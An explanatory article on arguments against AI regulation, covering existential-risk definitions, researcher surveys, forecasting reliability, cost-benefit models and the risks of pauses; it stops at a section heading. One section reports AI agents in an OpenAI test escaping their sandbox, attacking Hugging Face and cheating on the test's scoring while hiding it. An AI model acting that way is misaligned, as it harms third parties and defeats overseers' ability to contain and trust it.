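# Arguments against AI regulation: existential risk, world government and the interests involved

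## What kinds of AI rules are being argued about?

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and international agreements that governments and other institutions use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with familiar harms, such as biased hiring software or fraud with fake voices. A separate debate, which reached a wide public in 2023, is about the chance that successors to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Scientists, campaigners and some AI companies have asked for rules against that danger, ranging from published safety tests to a worldwide ban. Opponents argue that nobody has shown the danger to be real, that the rules would fail, or that the power to enforce them everywhere would threaten humanity too.

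### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An asteroid big enough to end human life would be one. The term also covers disasters that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow, and much of the case against global rules depends on this wider sense. Some writers prefer a narrower one. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, ties the word "existential" to the continued existence of humanity. He objects to critics who apply it to social media and calls this threat inflation, which means stirring up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

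Under the precautionary principle, a possibly dangerous activity should wait until someone shows it to be safe enough. In most countries, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted its evidence. Permissionless innovation is the opposite default, under which people may introduce a new technology unless someone shows harm. In the 1990s, anyone could open an online shop without asking a regulator, and the law dealt with fraud when it occurred.

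Few people hold either default without exceptions. Thierer wants permissionless innovation for AI in general, but he accepts that precaution may be right for pervasive automated policing with facial recognition and, to some degree, for weapons that operate without a human in control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) shaped the debate, is on the other side. He argues that humanity cannot approach existential risks by trial and error, but he considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself.

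Global governance means the rules, bodies and agreements that coordinate states without necessarily ruling them. For example, engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force write technical standards that networks everywhere adopt so that they can exchange data. A supranational body goes further, because its decisions bind its member states. The European Union is such a body in some fields, now including AI through its AI Act. World government would be a single authority with power to make and enforce law over all states, and none has ever existed. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, thought in 1951 that only "a single government, possessing a monopoly of all the major weapons of war" could save humanity from destroying itself before the century ended.

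People confuse these three terms in heated argument. Showing that a world government would be intolerable is not an argument against a United Nations forum on AI or shared technical standards.

### From voluntary promises to a world authority

The lightest rules are voluntary commitments, such as a company's promise to test its models before release or a professional association's code of conduct. No official can punish a breach. Thierer puts most of his hopes in such informal norms, which lawyers call soft law. He would even consider an international AI organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as long as it only promoted voluntary good practice and perhaps gave seals of approval to developers who follow it.

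Disclosure and audit rules legally require a developer to publish its safety plans, report accidents or let outside examiners check its claims, but the developer needs nobody's permission to build. Under licensing, a developer must win approval before it trains or releases a model. This is the purest form of the precautionary principle, and Thierer cites scholars who have proposed a standard of "unlawfulness by default" for algorithmic products. On the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government control of the internet, he lists a 2023 article he wrote with Neil Chilson against an "FDA for algorithms", a reference to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

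A pause stops a defined kind of work for a set time, or until certain conditions are met. It can be narrower than licensing, because it may apply to only a few laboratories. It can also be harsher, because those laboratories cannot earn an exemption through good conduct.

The next kind of rule is a treaty with inspections, in which states promise one another to respect limits and accept some form of verification that they comply. The usual model is nuclear control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states renounced nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors monitor their nuclear material. A state can decline to join such a treaty or can leave it, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A world authority could enforce its rules even on states that had never agreed to them or wanted to leave, which amounts to world government, at least in the field of AI.

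A few measures don't fit on this scale. Liability law lets people sue after a harm but imposes no requirements on developers beforehand. Export controls, such as the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, constrain another country without its consent or the involvement of an international body. Thierer distrusts export controls that cover whole classes of technology, though he accepts narrow ones against clearly hostile states.

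An argument against one of these rules may not apply to another. If inspectors could never find a secret AI project abroad, the case for a treaty would be much weaker, but the case for a national disclosure law would not, because a government can question companies on its own territory. The objection that a national pause would hand the lead to a rival power is weaker if the rival signs the same agreement and keeps it, and it hardly applies to a liability rule that costs careful developers little. Doubt about the danger is a strong argument against a ban, which is expensive if the danger is imaginary, but a much weaker one against audits, which might produce the missing evidence. An opponent who extends an objection from a heavy rule to a light one needs a further claim, such as that light rules tend to grow into heavy ones, and evidence for it.

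### What people asked for, 2023 to 2025

The calls that set off the present debate came close together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

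The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the six months writing shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. They also asked for new regulators, liability when AI causes harm, public money for safety research, and tracking of large pools of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A critic who shows that a six-month pause would be futile therefore answers only one of the letter's requests.

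OpenAI, the leading AI developer, made its own proposal on 22 May 2023. *Governance of superintelligence*, by chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt some of the agency's future requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law. The proposal also suggested limiting the yearly growth of frontier capability.

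OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It also wanted the agency to stick to existential risk and leave each country to settle questions such as what an AI may say. OpenAI did not explain what would happen to a state that refused inspection, so the plan could mean an ordinary treaty body or something closer to a world authority, and critics can attack either version. It rejected the idea of stopping superintelligence altogether, arguing that this would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. Opponents of regulation make much the same point about surveillance, but OpenAI's founders used it as a reason to go on building.

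Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 names on the day of publication. The statement proposes no policy. A signatory could favour a worldwide ban or only voluntary testing, so the statement is weak evidence that its signatories agree on any particular rule. The presence of so many executives also drew immediate suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy in its headline.

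In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do the work "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause and set its limit by reference to an existing model, the statement has no end date and concerns a kind of system that nobody had yet built. It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, or how.

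Its support was unusually broad. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures soon after the release, including those of Hinton, Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By September 2026, according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), executives at Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for slower development.

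### Thierer's study and the main objections

Thierer's study appeared in June 2023, amid this burst of proposals, and combines the general case against AI rules with the fear of world government. He argues that a worldwide regulator is "both unwise and unlikely to work", because no major power will bind itself while its adversaries advance, openly or in secret. He also considers whether efforts to address global AI risks could create different and even bigger existential risks. He expects strict control to hold back technologies that could reduce other threats to life, invite repressive surveillance, and possibly provoke conflict between states.

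Thierer starts from Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that technology may reach a level at which devastation becomes likely unless governments get far better at preventing it. He takes five means of control from Bostrom's work. Governments could keep dangerous information from spreading, restrict access to materials and equipment, deter wrongdoers by catching more of them, assess risks more carefully, and set up surveillance that could interrupt a destructive act before it happened. Thierer rejects worldwide surveillance outright and doubts that anyone can contain digital code. He sees more merit in restricting materials, deterrence and careful assessment, at least for autonomous weapons. Instead of a global regulator, he recommends constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies, modelled on the Cold War hotline and the loose network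 of organisations that runs the internet. He also wants the United States to keep pace with its adversaries.

The two halves of Thierer's thesis are in tension. If no major power will ever submit to a global regulator, that regulator cannot become a world tyranny. He can hold both claims only if a failed or partial attempt also does harm, and he gives some reasons to think it would. A country that freezes its own work may leave itself exposed to rivals that cheat. Governments that give up on treaties may turn to sabotage, as the United States and Israel probably did with Stuxnet, the computer virus that attacked Iran's nuclear programme. However, Thierer defines "existential" in terms of humanity's survival, but also uses it for the danger to a single nation that falls behind and for the loss of future inventions. Both could be grave, but it would take a further argument to show that either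 threatens the species.

Thierer's heaviest criticism was of the surveillance Bostrom described, which would monitor researchers everywhere. He wrote on the Technology Liberation Front that he had finished the study before OpenAI and Microsoft published their regulatory plans. An agency that supervised only the few projects above a high threshold would need to monitor far fewer people, so his objections to surveillance do not apply to it unchanged.

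Thierer draws on other writers for particular objections. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in 2022 that the United States has no real choice but to try to stay ahead of China, Russia and other rivals. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, replied to the pause letter by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses, he argued, while data and computing power are easy to obtain and have endless legitimate uses. Maxwell Tabarrok, in a 2022 essay on Bostrom's hypothesis, called global totalitarianism an existential risk of its own. Two prominent technology investors raise further objections. Peter Thiel worries that fear of catastrophe will lead people to accept a world state, and Marc Andreessen argues that large AI companies would benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

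| Objection | A proponent | Rules it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates define the danger too loosely to justify sweeping restrictions | Thierer | Licensing, pause, ban |
| Restrictions block inventions that would reduce other dangers | Thierer | Licensing, pause, ban |
| A country that holds back will fall behind its rivals | Tyler Cowen | National pause or ban |
| Nobody can reliably check compliance | John Villasenor | Pause, treaty |
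| Worldwide enforcement could end in totalitarian rule | Maxwell Tabarrok | World authority |
| Fear of catastrophe will win consent for a world state | Peter Thiel | World authority |
| Rules shield the leading companies from competition | Marc Andreessen | Licensing |

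## Is the danger too uncertain to regulate?

Thierer's complaint that advocates define the danger too loosely is part of a longer argument. A licence, a pause or a ban takes money and freedom from people who have harmed nobody, so a government should impose one only for reasons that those people could reasonably accept. The usual reason given is a probability, often put at 10%, that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Nobody can show how to calculate that probability, so the argument concludes that the government has no adequate reason. Most critics of this argument concede that the number is unreliable but deny that a government needs a reliable one before it acts.

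### Threat inflation and undefined harm

Thierer argues that nobody can define a risk without first defining the harm. He thinks this is hard within one country, and that getting different countries to agree on which AI harms matter most would be harder. On propaganda, for example, some scholars want controls on AI-generated disinformation, while free-speech advocates object that officials would first have to decide what disinformation is. The Biden administration caused this kind of dispute in 2022 when it tried to create a Disinformation Governance Board, and Thierer expects worse disputes between countries. He also fears that people who hear every new technology described as a catastrophe will ignore the warnings that deserve attention.

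The example fits "permanent disempowerment" better than extinction, which every government would count as a harm. A country could hand most of its decisions to machines while its citizens disagreed about whether they had lost anything they could not get back.

In a 2020 post on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer accepted that enforceable law is necessary when a threat's scope, severity and probability are all great enough. Nobody disputes the scope or severity of extinction, so by his own test the case for regulation depends on probability.

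*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) lists signs of an inflated threat, including religious language about godlike machines, allusions to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls and silence about what the controls would cost. Its leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The list is a fair guide to overheated prose, but it treats a call for sweeping controls as a symptom of panic, when such a call would be reasonable if the danger were real. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. These critics tend to rely on expert estimates.

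### What researchers estimate

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

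In the main question, the organisers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the same question in the 2023 round.

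These figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction, and the question sets no deadline. The sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than those who did.

The wording of the questions also has a large effect on the answers. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outdoing humans at every task by 2042, but when the organisers asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and the organisers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. AI Impacts argues in a *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its robustness. Even if the sampling is robust, the gap is still a reason to doubt the answers.

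Smaller and self-selected groups give more extreme estimates. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% before the event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from named individuals, ranging from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though the people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

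The 10% figure reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate". *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

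Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a later survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour that policy without fearing extinction.

### Numbers without a method

Hinton's admission is close to the thesis of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who write sceptically about claims made for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they look for a way to justify an estimate of the risk to someone who doubts it.

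One way to estimate the risk is from past experience. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have proposed several reference classes for AI catastrophe, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these has any bearing on whether engineers can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

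A tested theory could be used to estimate a risk even without past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can work out how often a huge one should strike. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an attempt to guess how much computing power a human-level machine would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that comparison far weaker than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't show whether people could control the machine.

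The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. A government might trust superforecasters, people who have predicted political events unusually well, without understanding their judgment. But predicting elections well is no evidence of skill at forecasting something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a thought experiment to show that scoring forecasts does a poor job of exposing people who exaggerate rare dangers.

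Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives an answer below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, G's average loss per question is on the order of 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, and the scores vary by far more than that through luck. An examiner would need about 1/0.01⁴ questions, or a hundred million, to be 95% sure that F will outscore G. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number is about a trillion.

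These numbers assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand questions might be enough under the logarithmic rule, but no forecaster has a record that long either.

The most careful forecasting exercise Narayanan and Kapoor know of is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

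Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Published medians can also anchor later guesses. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) may illustrate this, although the experiment was designed for a different purpose. It posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the typical answer was 10%. Models learn from text in which that number is common, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

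The two authors don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that such probabilities are useful and can inform policy even for rare events outside physics. But that doesn't make the particular numbers in this debate reliable, and the criticism of them is largely right. A 10% median is good evidence that many researchers are worried, but poor evidence that the chance is 10% rather than 1% or 30%.

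### Uncertainty cuts both ways

An unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which the essay first appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Englander asked how they could be so confident about that if nobody can estimate the danger. He accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

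Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote. They accept that forecasters may underestimate the danger, but they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a principle about state power that no forecast could confirm or refute. Like doubt about the danger itself, it is a much stronger argument against a ban than against a duty to report accidents. Governments also prepare for wars whose odds nobody can calculate, and few people think they should stop until the odds are known.

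Another reader of the essay contrasted AI with an asteroid. A government can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts and compare it with the danger if somebody does. AI has no such baseline, because developers work on control anyway to make products that do what customers want. A legislator needs to know how much a particular law would change the probability of doom, and can't work that out from the probability alone.

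### What a small risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, shows why even a small probability matters. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. Removing a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000 a person, still more than 1% of that output.

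These sums apply only if the rule removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, its value to each person is the original risk times the share removed times $10 million.

| Risk of death without the rule | Rule removes all of it | Rule removes a tenth | Rule removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |

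A law that removes a hundredth of a 1% risk is worth the same as one that eliminates a 0.01% risk. So someone who accepts the survey figures but doubts that a licence would make AI much safer can reach the same verdict as someone who thinks the danger is remote. A law that made a catastrophe more likely would be worse than no law, however large the original risk.

Jones builds the same two uncertainties into an economic model of spending on safety. With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Money can remove only a fraction φ of it, and each further dollar removes less than the one before:

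δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here x is spending per person, N is the number of people and α measures how effective the spending is. In his central case, the risk is 1% over a decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%. If spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best level of spending falls to 5.9% of output.

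Under some conditions, society should spend nothing on reducing the risk. In Jones's approximate test, the first dollar is worth spending only if ξ × T × W is greater than 1. Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's output. The central case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1%, the result is 0.3, so society should spend nothing. A person might well pay to eliminate a 0.1% risk entirely, but at the assumed effectiveness each dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending.

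Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Jones concluded in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, more than $310 billion a year, which is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

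This only partly answers the objection to made-up probabilities. Jones doesn't need to know the exact risk, and his advice is much the same at 1% and at 2%. But his range of 0% to 2% is itself a judgment, and with his other central assumptions the break-even risk is roughly 0.25% to 0.33%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is just above that, but it covers the period to 2100, so their figure for the next decade would be lower. The AI experts' median of 3% is far above the break-even risk. The disagreement that no one can settle therefore spans the point at which the advice changes, at least for expensive measures. Cheap measures that work well remain worthwhile at much lower risks.

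Narayanan and Kapoor distrust expected-value calculations for another reason. A person who counts every human who might ever live can make extinction so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, much as Pascal's wager makes belief in God rational at any odds. Jones's central case, however, puts no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter subtitled *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reject arguments from the far future as a guide for democratic governments because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

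All of this concerns spending on safety while AI development continues, but a ban would also forfeit whatever benefits AI would have brought. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighed growth against extinction and found that people would accept a far greater risk if AI also prolonged their lives. He told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. Jones's work can therefore be used to argue both for a large safety budget and against a halt.

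### The Hugging Face break-in

Since July 2026 the debate has included a real incident. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human instructions, when the agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. The Czech technology site SMARTmania summarises their findings in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat.

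The fullest sceptical reading comes from a 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal. Its two authors, who have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom, say they have no special knowledge of AI. They see no sign that the agents acted from wishes of their own. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the models learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured sandbox, and deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. They say that every high-profile incident has involved models in training, under conditions meant to test their limits, and they compare such tests to the flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something fails.

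Much of this is persuasive. The agents were trying to beat a test, and nothing in the findings suggests that they sought power or could have killed anyone. Inferring a risk of extinction from this incident still requires the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. But the comparison with test flights is too kind to OpenAI, because a careful manufacturer keeps its test failures from damaging other companies. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. To explain that, the authors point to training that rewarded deception without the trainers noticing, which is what people who fear a loss of control worry about. Better sandboxes would contain the agents but would not remove their tendency to deceive.

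Both sides can accept the same facts, which have some consequences for policy. Before July 2026, an opponent of regulation could dismiss the escape of AI agents from a leading laboratory as speculation. If the cause was bad security, that is a reason to require better security and let outsiders check it, but a much weaker reason for a worldwide ban.

The Breakthrough Journal article does not oppose all government action. It argues that attention should move from extinction to catastrophes that people might cause with AI. It mocks a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for setting nuclear war aside as a route to extinction because the world has too few warheads to kill everyone, and argues that hundreds of millions of deaths are surely bad enough. This is a sensible correction, but it barely changes Jones's arithmetic, because avoiding a 1% risk of death is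 worth $100,000 to a person whether or not the species survives.

Michael Lind, an American political writer, goes further. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), he argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He says there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence. He is also sceptical of industry self-regulation, on which Thierer relies, because most of the successful examples come from fields where little can go wrong. He cites Lina Khan as an ally. Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, has pointed out that officials can already charge companies that release dangerous products. But she also wrote that any new efforts should go ahead alongside enforcement of existing law. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that she once put the chance of doom at 15% and called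 herself an optimist.

Lind's division by use does not cover cases like the Hugging Face attack. The agents did their damage during a test inside a laboratory, before anyone had sold them to a hospital or a bank, so neither sector's regulator would have been supervising them. Courts can deal with such a break-in afterwards, but not with an extinction, so relying on them for the worst case is safe only if that case is very unlikely. Lind has no better way of establishing that than anyone else.

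## Could regulation make a catastrophe more likely?

Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone can still oppose regulation, because a badly chosen rule could raise that risk. Opponents have described several ways this could happen. Each depends on what the rule requires and on what developers and rival governments would do without it.

Two essays from 2023 cover many of the arguments that regulation could make a catastrophe more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, is a set of short fictional scenes on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI. 1a3orn does not expect every scene to come true, and some contradict one another, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* for an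 online debate about whether governments should halt AI research.

### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

In 1a3orn's opening scene, a company needs a federal agency's approval to launch a new model. The model is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, which breaks the agency's fairness clauses. Alice, who works on the company's safety team, thinks this hardly matters. She wants to investigate the model's unexplored abilities, which she fears are dangerous, but her manager threatens to fire her unless she works only on the face recognition problem. Congress wrote the rules before anyone had discovered the problem that worries her.

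Few people know how to look for catastrophic behaviour in a model, so it matters when the law makes them spend time on other tasks. 1a3orn expects this kind of waste to be common, and compares the agency to institutional review boards, which must approve research on human subjects in the United States. Critics accuse these boards of burying harmless studies in paperwork. In another scene, a small group can't get permission to use enough compute for a harmless study of how models work inside. The agency approves the requests of large AI laboratories and weapons companies, because its forms suit them and its officials know them. The real-life parallel is the National Environmental Policy Act. 1a3orn points out that it has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable energy projects.

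Even without the agency, however, Alice might have been moved to the next product launch. Her manager tells her that his own boss has grown more and more irritated over the two months she has already spent looking for dangerous abilities. A legal duty raises the risk only if the work it displaces would otherwise have gone ahead. The scene also depends on a law that lists particular harms and requires approval for each model. A law that required the company to publish its own safety plan and report accidents would leave Alice free to choose what to investigate, and might strengthen her position with her manager.

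Under *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, another LessWrong post, a commenter replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think a world without it is even more likely to end badly. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that supporters had written little about how regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them, might itself make extinction more likely. Ngo's complaint is fair, but studying the problem could lead to better rules as easily as to no rules.

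### Research that moves elsewhere

1a3orn also imagines the United States banning almost all AI research in a panic after a hit film in which an AI kills everyone within five seconds. American researchers move to India and Australia, which Washington can't pressure because it needs their help against China. Within one to four years AI is back at its old level, but the work now takes place in more countries, and mostly in those that care least about safety. The safety research Americans did on weak systems in the meantime turns out to be nearly useless. 1a3orn thinks this exact scenario is unlikely but expects something like it if the people most worried about AI get their way.

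Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would cover only one or more Western countries. She expects the least cautious researchers to take jobs with foreign laboratories, often remotely, while illegal laboratories rent computers abroad. Other companies would get around the legal definition of a frontier model by building models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using them more efficiently. Because careful people would obey the law, those still building powerful AI would on average be less careful than before.

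This reasoning is persuasive about bans, because researchers who are forbidden to do their work at home have a strong reason to leave. They have little reason to leave over a rule that makes their employer publish its test results. A government can also regulate companies based on where they sell instead of where they are located. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU, so a company that moves its laboratory abroad must still comply if it sells there.

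Rules that bind only a few developers also avoid much of the problem. A high compute threshold, such as the one OpenAI suggested in 2023, would place no new restrictions on most researchers. The few companies above it depend on huge data centres, which are harder to hide or move than people. Belrose replies that chips keep getting cheaper and smaller, so the pause becomes harder to enforce every year. A fixed threshold would therefore need regular revision and would work best in its first years.

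### When a pause ends

Belrose's main objection to a pause is that it would damage alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers make progress by testing a system, seeing how it fails and correcting it. During a pause they could test their ideas only on existing models, and in 2023 she thought developers could already align the best of these, GPT-4, quite well. She points to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory. She thinks little of that work proved useful and some of it spread mistaken ideas.

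Later events support only half of this argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could carry out long tasks and coordinate with hundreds of others, and researchers confined to GPT-4 could hardly have studied that behaviour. Belrose also argued that developers can correct models unusually reliably through gradient descent, a standard training procedure that adjusts all the numbers inside a model to improve its score. She thought it would almost surely make a secret murder plot less likely, because such a plot does nothing to improve the score. But cheating does improve the score when trainers fail to notice it, and according to the Breakthrough Journal, that is how OpenAI's agents learned to cheat and hide it.

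Her other objection is that capability might jump suddenly when a pause ends. If a government stops the training of larger models but lets chip companies carry on, chips will keep improving, but nobody will be allowed to use the better ones for training. Belrose calls this a hardware overhang. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. The jump might be so large that researchers could not use one well-tested generation of models to help control the next. Belrose believes that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from jumps of this kind.

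Her figures are for very long pauses. At the same rate, the improvement over the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 would be about 15%. That understates the overhang if companies keep buying chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a scenario in which a laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, and so quadruples during a one-year pause.

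A laboratory with a large stock of compute can make a jump but does not have to. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that a laboratory starting a year late could follow its original schedule and reach every milestone exactly twelve months later. Because it would have four times as much compute, this would take only an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the rest for safety research or for its customers.

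Commercial interest would not lead any laboratory to keep to the old schedule, so the law would have to replace the pause with a limit on the pace of development. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage this. She expects the end of a pause to become a culture war, with pressure to lift it quickly as other countries catch up. This is a good reason to distrust a moratorium with no plan for ending it, but the objection does not apply to audits or accident reports, which do not stop development.

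### The race with China

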